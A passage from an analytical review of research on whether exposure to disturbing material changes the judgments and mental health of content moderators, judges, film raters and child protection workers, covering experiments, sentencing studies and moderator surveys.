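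In interviews, some people who had read the original comments worried about absorbing the opinions in them. One said that comments about some baseball players made her wonder whether the players had done something wrong. This is closer to the illusory-truth effect than to emotional desensitization, since she had started to doubt the players rather than become more tolerant of insults.

### Replacing the target with a hobbit

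In *Reducing the Emotional Distress of Content Moderators through LLM-based Target Substitution*, Jafari and Allan changed the text more drastically, using a language model to replace the people under attack with fictional characters such as hobbits. Their 25 participants were university students who were women, Muslim or LGBTQ. Each judged 40 posts, half in their original form and half with a fictional target.

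This reduced average distress, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.54 to 0.46 for posts about the participant's own group and from 0.57 to 0.42 for posts about other groups. The posts also seemed less intense, but accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

The drop in accuracy could well reflect a shift toward leniency. Eighty percent of the posts were hateful, so a reviewer who became reluctant to flag would quickly lose accuracy. The paper reports only overall accuracy, which does not distinguish missed hate speech from wrongful flags.

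Even if participants did flag less, fading emotion may not be the reason. Hate speech attacks people because of who they are, and hobbits are not a protected group. A participant who judges an insult to hobbits harmless may have applied the definition correctly to the text they saw, but the researchers count this as an error because the original post was hateful. Hiding the target in the Korean experiment may have caused a milder version of the same problem, since the group with hidden targets had the lowest accuracy of the four.

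The best test would soften only the tone and keep every fact the policy depends on. The Korean group with softened wording comes closest to this and showed no sign of leniency, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

### Changes over months

None of these experiments tracked moderators' thresholds over months. Google's moderators took part for the longest, four weeks, but the comparison of their first two weeks with their last two was about how images were displayed. Jafari and Allan use "prolonged exposure" to mean four sessions of ten posts each, and they measured how distress changed across those sessions in only 12 people.

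The simulated task could be adapted for a longer study. A company could randomly assign recruits to a mild or a severe queue and have them judge a set of debatable images before they start work and again six months later. Both groups would learn the policy and receive coaching. If only the recruits in the severe queue became more lenient or stricter, the content of the queue would be the likely cause.

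The nearest evidence so far comes from comparing people with different amounts of experience. Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022), in *Awe versus aww*, asked more than 300 experienced moderators to judge whether 200 invented posts were acceptable. The researchers tested whether pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks would reduce stress. They concluded that negative emotions from the work build up and probably cancel most of the benefit. People who had been moderators longer experienced the task more negatively.

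Emotional desensitization would predict the opposite, with experienced moderators reacting less. The result is more surprising if the most distressed moderators tend to quit, because the veterans who remain should then be unusually resilient. But veterans may differ from newcomers in other ways, and a bad experience could reflect exhaustion as much as a strong reaction to the posts. The finding is also about how moderators felt, not whether veterans accepted more or fewer of the 200 posts.

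## Records and simulations from judges, film raters and child protection workers

Judges, film raters and child protection workers also apply standards to disturbing material, often for years. Courts keep dated records of real decisions, so researchers can follow judges for months, which none of the experiments on moderation did. Some courts also assign cases at random, so one judge may get a worse run of cases than a colleague by chance, which is almost as good as an experiment.

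Court records can show whether sentences became harsher or more lenient, but not whether judges became worse at telling cases apart, because there is no agreed right sentence for a case. The legal seriousness of a crime is also a poor measure of how upsetting the evidence was.

### New judges with mild or grave caseloads

*Relative Judgments* (Leibovitch, 2016) tested whether Pennsylvania judges sentence a case more leniently when their other cases are more serious. Comparing judges from different courts would not answer this question, because prosecutors and local customs also differ, and tough judges may end up in tough courts.

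Leibovitch instead relied on the fact that random assignment evens out caseloads only over many cases. In the first few months, one new judge may draw mostly serious crimes and another mostly minor ones. Pennsylvania gives each offense a gravity score from 1 to 14, and Leibovitch used these scores to find pairs of newly elected judges who had started in the same district and year but with caseloads that differed in severity. The caseloads evened out after about three months on average. Leibovitch compared only the sentences given after that, when both judges in a pair were getting similar cases.

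Leibovitch (2017) reports in *Punishing on a Curve* that judges who had started with milder cases gave sentences two months longer on average, or 25% of the eight-month average sentence. The gap disappeared after about six months. The two groups' cases were similar in gravity, defendants' criminal records and the share that went to trial, and the judges themselves were similar in gender, party and previous legal work.

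Another result is closer than sentence length to the yes-or-no decisions that moderators make. Pennsylvania's guidelines recommend a range of sentences for each case, with a higher range for aggravated cases. Judges who had started with milder cases were 6.4 percentage points more likely to use the aggravated range or go above the guidelines. Written standards therefore did not prevent the effect, although these guidelines leave judges more discretion than many moderation rules leave moderators.

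This is the direction a contrast effect predicts. But these judges seem to have compared cases with ones from months before, whereas people in the laboratory experiments compared items from the same session. If moderators do the same as the judges, a first quarter of especially disturbing content could make them more lenient well into the second.

Emotional desensitization could produce the same pattern, since judges who had dealt with graver crimes may have been less shocked by the later ones. Leibovitch had no measure of the judges' feelings. The study also compares the two groups only with each other, so it can't show whether grave cases made judges lenient, mild cases made them strict, or both. All the judges were new, and three months of unusual cases might have little effect on a judge with 20 years of cases to draw on.

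### Police, prosecutors and doctors

Leibovitch also reviews studies of other professions with similar findings. Police in high-crime areas treat prostitution and drug offenses as less serious than police in quieter areas do. Junior prosecutors tend to insist on harsher plea deals than senior ones, and prosecutors say in interviews that they become more lenient over time, especially after moving to more serious felonies.

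These studies are weaker evidence than the sentencing records because their findings could have other explanations. Police with many serious crimes to solve may ignore minor ones because they are short of time. A prosecutor who becomes more lenient may have learned what penalty a typical case warrants, just as a new moderator learns the policy.

An old medical study more closely resembles a queue that software has already filtered. Doctors examined 389 children to see who needed their tonsils out, and the children one doctor cleared went on to the next. Each of three doctors in the chain recommended surgery for about half of the children the previous doctor had cleared. The doctors may have been comparing each child with the others in the room. However, the numbers would have been the same if the doctors were bad at diagnosis and expected about half of all children to need surgery.

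The effect can also reverse, depending on what people compare. In the 1960s, California judges thought the prison terms they had to give the first marijuana offenders were extremely harsh, and recommended release after the minimum term. But the parole board mostly dealt with prisoners serving at least 30 months, so the marijuana sentences looked short to its members, and they refused early release. The board saw graver offenders than the courts did but was less lenient, apparently because it compared time served rather than crimes.

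Leibovitch argues that courts that hear only minor offenses may become permanently harsher because their caseloads never even out. A company that gives some moderators only spam and others only violence could have the same problem. The proposed remedy for courts is to show judges how their colleagues elsewhere sentence the same offense. A company could easily do the same by showing moderators how colleagues from other queues labeled the same borderline posts.

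### Sentences after a murder case

*Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023), a working paper last revised in February 2023, found a change in the opposite direction in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. It analyzed 117,915 felony sentences by 56 judges between 2011 and 2022. In the 10 days after sentencing someone for first-degree murder, judges gave other defendants sentences that were 97 days longer on average, an increase equal to 13% of the mean sentence.

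Srinivasan studied murder sentencings by judges who had not sentenced another murderer in the previous 100 days. The comparison group for each sentencing was judges in the same courthouse who did not sentence a murderer during that period. The estimate is the change in the first judge's sentences minus the change in the comparison group's, adjusted for the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's race, gender and age. Before the murder sentencing, the two groups' adjusted sentences differed by less than five days on average.

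Srinivasan counts probation as zero days in prison, so the increase could mean that judges imprisoned more people, gave longer terms, or both. Sentences still averaged 37 days longer over the following 90 days, though the main effect seems to have faded after about 40 days.

The result is less certain than its p-value of under 0.001 suggests. The calculation treats sentences as independent, though only 56 judges handed them all down. Srinivasan justifies this on the grounds that cases were largely assigned at random, but could not confirm that every case in the sample was. Serious charges were also about 2% more common in the 10 days after a murder sentencing. The analysis adjusts for the class of the charge, but the cases in those 10 days may also have been worse than usual for their class.

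The finding has several possible explanations. The judge has just imposed a sentence of at least 20 years, and that number could act as an anchor and pull later sentences upward. If so, the finding has little to do with moderators, who don't choose numbers. But the murder may also have left the judge angry, afraid or convinced that violent crime is common, and a video of a killing could do the same to a moderator.

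Srinivasan favors a salience explanation, in which judges punish defendants who remind them of the murderer. The increase was 186 days larger for defendants of the murderer's race than for other defendants. Since that gap is nearly twice the average effect, defendants of other races probably saw little or no increase. The increase was also 211 days larger for defendants who faced the more serious charges, where judges have more discretion, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

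If moderators react in this way, their thresholds would shift unevenly. A moderator who had just watched a massacre might start to remove harmless posts by people who look or sound like the killer, and judge everything else as before. The moderator would then be not only stricter but also worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, and the average removal rate might barely change.

Srinivasan doubts that emotion is the cause because emotional states rarely last 40 days. That is true of ordinary anger but not of PTSD. The stronger objection is that these judges deal with violent crime all the time, so one more case should not upset them much.

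### Why the two court studies differ

| | Pennsylvania | Cook County |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Newly elected | Mostly experienced |
| Exposure | A graver caseload for about three months | One first-degree murder sentencing |
| Effect on other sentences | About 2 months shorter | 97 days longer |
| Size relative to the average sentence | 25% | 13% |
| Duration | About six months | About 40 days |

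Both findings could be right. Months of grave cases may make ordinary crimes seem less serious to a judge, while a single murder case may make the judge harsher for a few weeks. Srinivasan compared judges' sentences before and after a murder sentencing, so the study would miss leniency that had built up over years. Leibovitch averaged over a long period, so a few harsh weeks would be hard to see.

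The range-frequency model also gives little reason to expect contrast in Cook County, where judges sentence murderers regularly, so another murder does not extend the range of crimes they have seen. In Pennsylvania, a new judge's first few serious cases could extend that range a great deal.

Srinivasan's judges had also usually been handling the murder case for a year or more before the sentencing, so they may have seen the worst evidence long before the 10 days in which sentences rose. A moderator decides on a video within minutes of seeing it. The effect of a shock might be larger for moderators, or it might be over by the end of the shift.

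A company could check for both effects in its own records. If moderators respond as the judges in these courts seem to, those with more severe queues should be more lenient overall but stricter just after an exceptionally bad item. Researchers who looked only at years of service would not see either effect clearly, and the two could partly cancel out.

### Asylum judges and the wish to look consistent

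Decisions can also become more lenient over a series of cases for reasons unrelated to their content. Plonsky, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects*, analyzed 386,109 asylum decisions by US immigration judges and 20,796 jury decisions from an 18th-century London criminal court. In both, decisions became more lenient later in the sequence.

This trend persisted over breaks. Tiredness is the usual explanation for such trends, but rest should undo a trend caused by tiredness. The trend was also stronger among more experienced decision-makers.

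Desensitization does not fit the asylum decisions either. Asylum seekers often describe violence and persecution, and a judge who had grown numb to such accounts should find them less compelling and refuse more people, but the judges became more generous. Growing numb to crime would make the London juries more lenient, so their records alone could not have ruled out desensitization.

Plonsky and colleagues think the decision-makers wanted to be consistent, or at least to appear so. On this account, decisions drift toward whichever side is more likely to challenge them. A judge who has granted several requests may worry that the next applicant, if refused, will appeal and cite a similar case that succeeded, and each grant gives later applicants more such cases to cite.

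The researchers inferred this motive from the pattern of decisions, which is indirect evidence. Srinivasan cites a 2016 study of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires that found another effect of case order, the gambler's fallacy. People who commit it expect a run of similar cases to end, so they hesitate to make the same decision again. This could occur alongside a slow trend toward leniency, and one series of decisions may reflect several such processes.

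Moderators also face scrutiny, and its source could determine whether they become more lenient or stricter. Leaving doubtful posts up is the safest choice if most challenges come from users whose posts were removed, but removing them is safest if a quality assessor mainly looks for missed violations. Both pressures could grow with experience, so a company that found its experienced moderators more lenient than its new ones would need to rule out the effect of scrutiny before attributing the difference to disturbing content.

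### Parents who watched a series of film scenes

Film rating resembles moderation more closely than sentencing does. Raters watch violent or sexual material and sort it into a few categories. In the United States, a PG-13 rating cautions parents about children under 13, and an R rating means anyone under 17 needs an adult with them.

The best-known evidence that exposure loosens such judgments comes from parents. In *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2014) showed 1,000 American parents six short scenes from popular films in random order. After each scene, the parents gave the minimum age at which a child should see the film. The average fell from 16.9 years at the start to 13.9 at the end for violence, and from 17.2 to 14.0 for sex. Both averages moved from close to an R rating to close to PG-13.

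The scenes were new each time, so the change was more general than the moral-repetition effect. It also crossed categories. According to the research group's press release, *Parents become less sensitive to violence and sex in movies, study finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2014), parents who watched violent scenes also became more lenient about sex, and vice versa.

However, a drop of three years in about 20 minutes is suspiciously large. Every parent watched disturbing scenes, so boredom or a recalibrated scale could explain the drop, as they could for Langenkamp's ratings. A parent who answers 17 for the first scene also has a lot of room to lower later answers and very little to raise them.

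The parents who had watched the most films, 11 or more in the previous week, began at 16.6 years, almost the same as everyone else, but ended at 12. If exposure had permanently loosened their standards, they should have started much lower. The effect may therefore wear off between sessions and return quickly, although people who watch that many films differ from other parents in many ways.

### Justified violence

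A follow-up experiment largely failed to repeat the result. In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (2018), Romer, Jamieson and colleagues randomly assigned 610 parents to watch four 90-second scenes of gun violence that was either justified, as when a hero defends someone, or relatively unjustified. The researchers had cut the blood and suffering from the scenes. This time they also asked how agitated, disturbed, upset or sad each scene made parents feel.

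Parents became more upset as they watched more scenes, whether or not the violence was justified, but they also became slightly more accepting of justified violence relative to unjustified violence. The gap between the two groups' minimum ages widened by about 0.3 years from the first scene to the fourth, a tenth of the fall in the earlier experiment.

Emotional desensitization therefore can't explain how the parents' feelings and judgments changed. Romer and colleagues describe the change as normative desensitization, meaning that parents who watched justified violence increasingly thought the characters were right to use it. How justified the violence seemed to parents predicted how their answers changed from scene to scene, but their emotions did not. Their emotions were still related to how strict they were on average.

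The researchers acknowledge that four scenes may have been too few to numb parents, and that parents were already less strict after the first scene than in 2014. But nothing in the results suggests that parents were becoming numb.

This could matter to moderators who decide whether a post glorifies violence or shows someone defending themselves. If they see hundreds of videos in which the violence looks deserved, they might start to excuse more of it while remaining just as upset by it. This is much less likely under a rule that bans all footage of a shooting.

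### Professional film raters

The Motion Picture Association of America employs parents to rate films. Romer and colleagues suggested in 2014 that these raters lose sensitivity as the parents in the experiment did. Romer told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that a film might go from R to PG-13 "just by watching it a second time." But the researchers did not test any professional raters, and the parents in the experiment did not watch any scene twice.

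The ratings have become more permissive. The amount of gun violence in the most popular PG-13 films has tripled since 1985, and by 2012 it exceeded the amount in popular R-rated films. In the 2018 experiment, even fairly relaxed parents thought justified gun violence was suitable only from about age 15, which suggests that the raters had become more lenient than the public.

Raters' exposure is only one possible reason. Studios can get a lower rating by leaving out blood, and PG-13 films typically omit the consequences of violence, so the raters may have applied the same standard to different films. The association could test for a shift in judgment by having current raters rate films from the 1980s without telling them the original ratings, and comparing their ratings with those of recruited parents who are new to rating.

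### Trauma symptoms and judgments of risk

Child protection workers also decide whether a situation is serious enough to act on, and many have symptoms of trauma. In *The influence of clinicians' previous trauma exposure on their assessment*, Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues (2010) had 96 Canadian child welfare workers interview actors playing clients and then complete standard risk assessments. Workers with more traumatic experiences at work, more stress and more post-traumatic symptoms were less likely to conclude that a child was at risk, although alertness to threat might be expected to make them see more danger.

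An earlier conference abstract by Regehr, Shlonsky and colleagues (2009), *Assessing Children's Risk of Abuse*, is hard to reconcile with this finding. It reports that trauma exposure and symptoms had "limited impact" on the assessments. It gives the number of workers as 94, but its percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 96, so it probably describes the same experiment. If so, the link with lower risk ratings may depend on how the researchers analyzed the data.

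Of the workers in the 2009 account, 13.5% had dealt with a child's death from maltreatment, 61.5% had received threats and 18.8% had severe symptoms. The workers' judgments varied a lot, even though the researchers had designed both cases to show moderate risk. In one case, 70% of workers got the right answer with a form based on statistical predictors of abuse, compared with 40% with a form based on expert consensus. The choice of form may have mattered more than anything about the workers, which is encouraging for companies that can improve their written policies more easily than their moderators' working lives.

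A later experiment also linked symptoms to lower ratings, but not to decisions. In *Suicide Risk Assessments*, Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues (2015) had 34 experienced social workers and 37 students interview two actors who played suicidal patients. After each 15-minute interview, participants decided whether the patient needed to be hospitalized, then filled in three rating scales.

Participants with more post-traumatic symptoms gave lower ratings on three of the six combinations of patient and scale. These correlations ranged from −0.24 to −0.32, so symptoms accounted for 6% to 10% of the variation in ratings. The other three correlations were close to zero or too weak to be significant. Symptoms did not predict who recommended hospital, so the results for severity ratings and decisions again differed.

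Burnout was not related to the ratings, though the participants reported less emotional exhaustion than other groups of workers usually do. Participants who had lost a patient to suicide were no more or less likely than others to recommend hospital. Experienced workers were not more lenient either. The students, who had the least exposure, were less likely than the experienced workers to want the younger patient hospitalized, perhaps because they were closer to that patient's age and saw the distress as normal.

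Regehr and colleagues suggest that people with symptoms may avoid questions that would bring up suicidal thoughts, overlook warning signs, or tolerate more risk. Only tolerating more risk is a change in threshold. Someone who avoids questions has less information and should become worse at telling high risk from low. Moderators can't question anyone, but they would lose information in the same way if they stopped a video early or muted the sound.

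None of this proves that symptoms cause lower ratings, because the researchers could not assign people to have symptoms. Workers who underestimate danger may also end up in more dangerous situations and develop symptoms as a result.

Stress during an interview may have the opposite effect. *Experience Effects on Risk Assessments* cites a 2012 experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which child protection workers rated the risk to a child higher in the same case when the actor playing the parent was confrontational. This resembles the difference between the two court studies, which found more severity after a recent shock and less after long exposure. But a parent's aggression is also evidence about the child's safety, so the workers may have been right to rate the risk higher. A moderator might similarly receive an abusive appeal from a user, but the abuse is much weaker evidence of whether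 the original post broke the rules.

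## Surveys of distress and burnout among content moderators

Many moderators report distress, and those who see disturbing material every day report more than those who see it less often. It is much less certain how many have a psychiatric disorder. The surveys also don't show whether distressed moderators judge posts differently, because almost none of the researchers asked about judgment.

### Two surveys with the same questionnaires

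*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, by Spence and colleagues, describes one of the first large surveys of content moderators. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and social media and encouraged them to share the survey with colleagues. Of the 213 people who started it, 167 finished. On average, they were 34 years old and had been moderators for more than four years.

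Respondents filled in three questionnaires. The CORE-10 has ten questions about distress in the past week and is scored from 0 to 40. The second covers wellbeing over the past two weeks. The researchers wrote the third to cover secondary and vicarious trauma. It has 17 statements, such as "most people are not trustworthy," and is scored from 17 to 85.

On the CORE-10, 34.6% of the moderators surveyed were in the moderate-to-severe range, and 47.6% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. 6.9% were in the healthy range. In another study, about a quarter of police officers who dealt with child abuse material scored in the clinical range for depression and anxiety. On the wellbeing scale, 27.4% of the moderators scored low, compared with about 15% of the general population.

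People harmed by the job may be more likely to answer an open survey like this, and the researchers could not confirm that every respondent was a moderator. Spence and DeMarco (2025, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*) therefore repeated the survey at a single company that moderates for the entertainment industry. About 80% of its moderators (160 people) took part.

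Distress was less common at the company, where 24.4% of moderators were in the moderate-to-severe range and 34% scored 13 or more. Another 24.4% were in the healthy range, over three times the share in the first survey. This is consistent with contented moderators having mostly ignored the first survey. But the company's moderators were also younger, newer to the job and mostly in Asia, and 44% saw distressing content less than once a month or never.

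The moderators' average CORE-10 score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a study of 535 adults from the general population. The gap is smaller with students, who are closer to these moderators in age. In a survey of British students, 17.2% were in the moderate-to-severe range.

### Daily exposure

Moderators at the company who saw distressing content every day scored about 9 points higher for secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. That is roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, though the true difference could plausibly be from 3 to 15 points. Their CORE-10 scores were about 4.5 points higher. As in the first survey, wellbeing did not differ significantly between the two groups.

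The scores look more like a single jump at daily exposure than the dose-response effect Spence and DeMarco describe. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored 8.7 points above those who saw it weekly or monthly and 8.9 points above those who saw it less often than that, so the two less exposed groups had almost the same average. Harm may begin only when exposure is daily, or moderators with daily exposure may work in specialized queues that are worse in other ways.

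Of the 46 moderators exposed to disturbing content daily, 16 (35%) had healthy or low scores on the CORE-10 distress measure, compared with 75 (66%) of the other 114.

The first survey asked moderators how often they saw something the average person might find upsetting. As in the Polish surveys of hate speech, people who have grown used to such material may not count it, and those with nightmares may remember every bad video. Both errors would make the link between exposure and symptoms look stronger than it is. Using records of what each person reviewed would avoid these errors.

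In the first survey, the link between exposure and symptoms was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for whether moderators had supportive colleagues, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt guilty about taking breaks. The researchers conclude that a good working environment can protect moderators from the effects of the content. But distressed people may also talk to colleagues less and feel guiltier about breaks. If so, their distress partly explains their answers, and adjusting for those answers could hide a real effect of exposure. A finding that exposure does less harm to moderators with supportive colleagues would be evidence of protection, but this analysis did not test for that.

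*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found no clear link between symptoms and hours of exposure. The researchers surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, who spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing content. They suspect that employers' limits on daily exposure left too little variation to find a link. This result is compatible with Spence and DeMarco's, since whether exposure is daily or occasional may matter more than whether it lasts two or four hours a day.

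### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

Gauthier and colleagues used questionnaires for specific disorders and also conducted clinical interviews with a small group in the United States. This group consisted of 19 moderators and 26 comparison workers, who labeled ordinary data or provided technical support.

| Moderators | Method | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| International (166) | Questionnaire | Probable PTSD | 26% |
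| International (166) | Questionnaire | Probable depression | 48% |
| United States (19) | Questionnaire | Probable PTSD | 26% |
| United States (19) | Interview | Current PTSD | 5% |
| United States (19) | Questionnaire | Probable depression | 42% |
| United States (19) | Interview | Current mood disorder | 16% |

Among the 19 American moderators, the questionnaire indicated PTSD in five, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The sample is too small for either rate to be precise. Still, the gap is a reason not to read the other surveys' percentages as rates of illness. A high questionnaire score is grounds for seeing a clinician, who then checks whether the symptoms amount to a disorder.

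The interviewers rated moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations more severe than those of the comparison workers. Much of this difference may come from how the interview works, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators qualified because of their work, but only one comparison worker did, and the other 25 apparently counted as zero. The two groups' scores on the PTSD questionnaire did not differ significantly.

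The results for depression are less open to this objection. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, and none of the 26 comparison workers did. Eleven moderators had a history of major depression, compared with seven comparison workers, but some of those episodes may have come before the job. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly in depression.

### Coping

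Psychologists often divide coping into three styles. Problem-focused coping means acting on the source of the stress or planning how to deal with it. Emotion-focused coping means trying to feel better, for instance by seeking comfort from others. Avoidant coping includes denial and using alcohol or drugs.

At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who relied more on problem-focused coping had less distress, less secondary trauma and better wellbeing. Those who relied more on avoidant coping were worse off on all three. The findings for emotion-focused coping are unclear because the paper links it to fewer symptoms in one passage and more in another.

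Gauthier and colleagues also found more PTSD and depression symptoms among international moderators who used avoidant coping. In the American sample, avoidant coping predicted symptoms three months later. This order makes it less likely that illness alone caused the avoidance, but the moderators who avoided most at the start may already have been the most unwell.

*Content moderator coping strategies* uses the sample from the first survey to study moderators' behavior. Moderators who talked to colleagues about difficult material had fewer symptoms, while talking to people outside work made no measurable difference. About 40% of the smokers said they smoked more than before they took the job, and about a fifth of respondents said they drank more. Both groups had more symptoms, but the researchers note that poor mental health could lead people to smoke and drink.

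Two-thirds of the sample used wellbeing services, and their symptoms were no better or worse than those of the rest. At the single company, people who used the services had less secondary trauma but not significantly less distress. Neither result is a good test of the services, since people who feel bad have more reason to use them.

One of the 11 moderators interviewed for *Content Moderators’ Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online* (Spence, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) described a team in which people could ask someone else to take over images they found too difficult. The most sensitive moderators on such a team would judge fewer of the worst items, and anyone comparing labels across the team would have to allow for this.

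### Eighteen months of resilience training

Most of these surveys questioned people only once. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed moderators at TaskUs for 18 months while the company offered them resilience training. Mental health professionals and coaches ran sessions during paid time on skills such as calming the nervous system, and 80% to 90% of employees attended.

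The study began with 311 moderators in their first three months at the company. All of them answered a second survey after 5 to 10 months in the job, but only 131 answered a third after 11 to 16 months. The table gives the averages for those 131 people.

| Measure | Possible scores | First survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress | 10–50 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| Burnout | 10–50 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
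| Satisfaction from helping others | 10–50 | 45.2 | 43.6 |
| Resilience | 0–40 | 35.7 | 34.9 |

All four averages got slightly worse. The changes in burnout, satisfaction and resilience were statistically significant, but the change in secondary traumatic stress was not. Savio and colleagues emphasize the non-significant result because trauma was the program's main target. But secondary traumatic stress rose by 1.0 points, almost as much as burnout, which rose by 1.2. Its rise missed significance because people's trauma scores varied more, so the study is weak evidence that the two changed differently.

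Average trauma and burnout scores stayed in the range that counts as low on the questionnaire, but the training may have had little to do with this. The study had no comparison group of moderators without the training. TaskUs also screens applicants for traits that it expects to protect them, so its moderators may have been unusually resilient from the start.

The first survey also came too late to measure moderators' condition before exposure, because they had already been in the job for about two months on average. TaskUs says its moderators get used to the work within four weeks, so the largest changes may have happened before the survey.

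Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to deny some moderators training for the sake of a comparison. They suggest comparing different programs, or different amounts of the same one. A company could also introduce a new program at one site a few months before another, so that everyone would eventually get it.

All six authors worked for TaskUs, and the company's own ethics board exempted the study from review. None of the six was involved in delivering the training or managing the moderators, and they report the unfavorable changes plainly. But employees may hesitate to tell their employer's researchers that they are struggling, even when promised confidentiality.

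### The employer's findings on severe and moderate content

TaskUs has also studied whether milder content affects moderators. According to the company's summary, *Perceptions and Experiences of Severe Content in Content Moderation Teams* drew on interviews with 34 TaskUs moderators in the United States and the Philippines and a survey of 166 support staff. Moderators said severe material, such as torture or child abuse, had distressed them at first but that they had adapted. They did not report significant lasting harm, which the company attributes to its wellness program.

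Moderators found milder material, such as bullying and political posts, less distressing than graphic content but often harder to judge. It had fewer guidelines and needed more interpretation, so they felt they had to rush to meet their targets. Some preferred graphic content because the decisions were easier.

TaskUs has since given more weight to the risks of milder material. Its *How to protect moderators from the effects of less severe content* describes a book chapter, co-written by TaskUs researchers, on how such content can damage moderators' health and performance when policies are vague and workflows are fragmented.

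UNI Global Union, an international federation of labor unions, surveyed 206 moderators for *The People Behind the Screens*, and more than 80% said their employer needed to do more to support them. This is consistent with the low symptom scores at TaskUs, because a healthy moderator can still think the support is poor. A union's contacts also probably include more dissatisfied workers than a company's volunteers do.

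### Burnout from content, quotas and contracts

Burnout questionnaires cannot separate the effects of disturbing content from those of the job's other pressures. The questionnaire TaskUs used includes the statement "I feel overwhelmed because my work load seems endless," which is not about content. In the second survey, burnout and secondary traumatic stress had a correlation of 0.74, so people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. This could be because traumatic content exhausts people, because exhaustion makes content harder to bear, or because a bad manager makes both worse.

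Content and working conditions may affect moderators differently, based on the first survey by Spence and colleagues. Frequent exposure was associated with more distress and trauma but not with lower wellbeing, while feeling bad about taking breaks was associated with more distress, more trauma and lower wellbeing. The researchers suggest that the content causes symptoms and the endless flow of work lowers wellbeing. They also acknowledge that being unable to step away from the queue may itself be a symptom.

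Quotas are a plausible cause of that guilt. Some moderators review up to 1,000 items a day, and *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) cites a platform that expected 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each. But burnout also occurs without quotas or employment contracts. Spence and DeMarco cite research on volunteer moderators, who burned out from their workload and harmful content and often faced abuse from users.

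In Gauthier's two samples, nearly 80% of the international moderators earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less, while 58% of the American moderators earned at least $90,000. Yet the shares with probable PTSD and depression were similar. This is not good evidence that pay is unimportant, because the American sample was very small, and living costs and the meaning of the questions differ between countries.

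There is even less evidence on insecure contracts. To protect respondents' anonymity, Spence and colleagues did not ask them in the first survey who employed them. Gauthier and colleagues did ask, but did not include the answers in their models of PTSD and depression. They found more depression among moderators who thought their company cared little about wellness, though depressed people may also view their employer more negatively.

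Other screen-based jobs can be stressful. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said moderation had improved their wellbeing. The company gave moderators a more specialized wellbeing service, which may be part of the reason. To isolate the effect of content, researchers would need to compare people who have the same pay, quotas and support but review different material.

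### Why the true rate of harm is hard to establish

No one has a list of the world's moderators from which to draw a random sample, so researchers can recruit openly without knowing who is answering, or work with an employer that controls access. The company in Spence and DeMarco's survey sent the link to its staff and does not want the data shared, so other researchers cannot check the analysis.

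Confidentiality agreements add to the problem. Some of the moderators interviewed by Spence and colleagues were unsure what they could tell even their friends and families. These moderators may ignore outside surveys. With an employer's survey, moderators may worry about who will see their answers. Nearly a third of the moderators at the single company had at least some concern about the confidentiality of its wellbeing service, and they may have been just as wary of a questionnaire sent through their managers, even an anonymous one.

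The questionnaires are often poorly suited to moderators' work. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 papers that tested mental health scales in related occupations and identified 12 scales that researchers could adapt for moderators. Most come from professions such as therapy and nursing, where workers meet the people they help. One burnout scale includes a question about whether patients or clients blame the respondent for their problems, but moderators have no clients. The scale TaskUs used includes questions about satisfaction from helping people, whom moderators rarely see or hear from.

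Some scales also count exposure toward the score. Half of the eight items in the Vicarious Trauma Scale concern the nature of the person's work, such as whether it involves distressing material. A moderator with a more distressing queue will score higher even without symptoms. A study that used this scale to test whether exposure causes trauma would be measuring exposure both as the cause and as part of the outcome.

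Comparisons between countries are risky as well. Gonzalez and Matias found that only one of the 12 scales, a short wellbeing index from the World Health Organization, had been tested in as wide a range of languages and countries as the industry covers. They advise against ranking companies or countries by scores on the other 11. People may also hide symptoms if they could lose their job over a diagnosis.

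Surveys of current employees miss everyone who has quit. If the job makes people ill and they leave within a year, a company could have healthy moderators and still be harming many of the people it hires.

### Symptoms and decisions

None of the surveys that scored symptoms measured how accurately or leniently people moderated. The only evidence about decisions comes from the TaskUs interviews, in which participants said rushing through ambiguous content could lower their accuracy and quality scores. They blamed speed and unclear rules rather than numbness. TaskUs does not report the scores, so it is unclear whether rushed moderators missed more violations, removed more acceptable posts, or both.

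The moderators who said they had adapted to severe content may well have been describing emotional desensitization. But they also said the policies on such content were clear, and a weaker emotional reaction should matter least when the policy is clear. Decisions about bullying and harassment were less certain, and moderators did not describe becoming numb to that content.

A symptom score cannot be used to measure a moderator's decision threshold, partly because it adds up reactions that could push decisions in opposite directions. Gonzalez and Matias list both numbness and persistent high alert among the symptoms of vicarious trauma, so a moderator who is mostly numb could have the same high score as one who is constantly on alert. Other symptoms, such as headaches or trouble keeping work separate from home, have no obvious connection to either reaction.

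*Content moderator coping strategies* cites Pinchevski's argument that companies hire people as moderators because the content affects them, and that their reaction is how they recognize that something is disturbing. On this view, a moderator who stopped reacting would become worse at the job. That would matter mainly where moderators judge content by how it makes them feel. The surveys did not test whether moderators who react less miss disturbing content more often.

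### Why those who stay can look hardened

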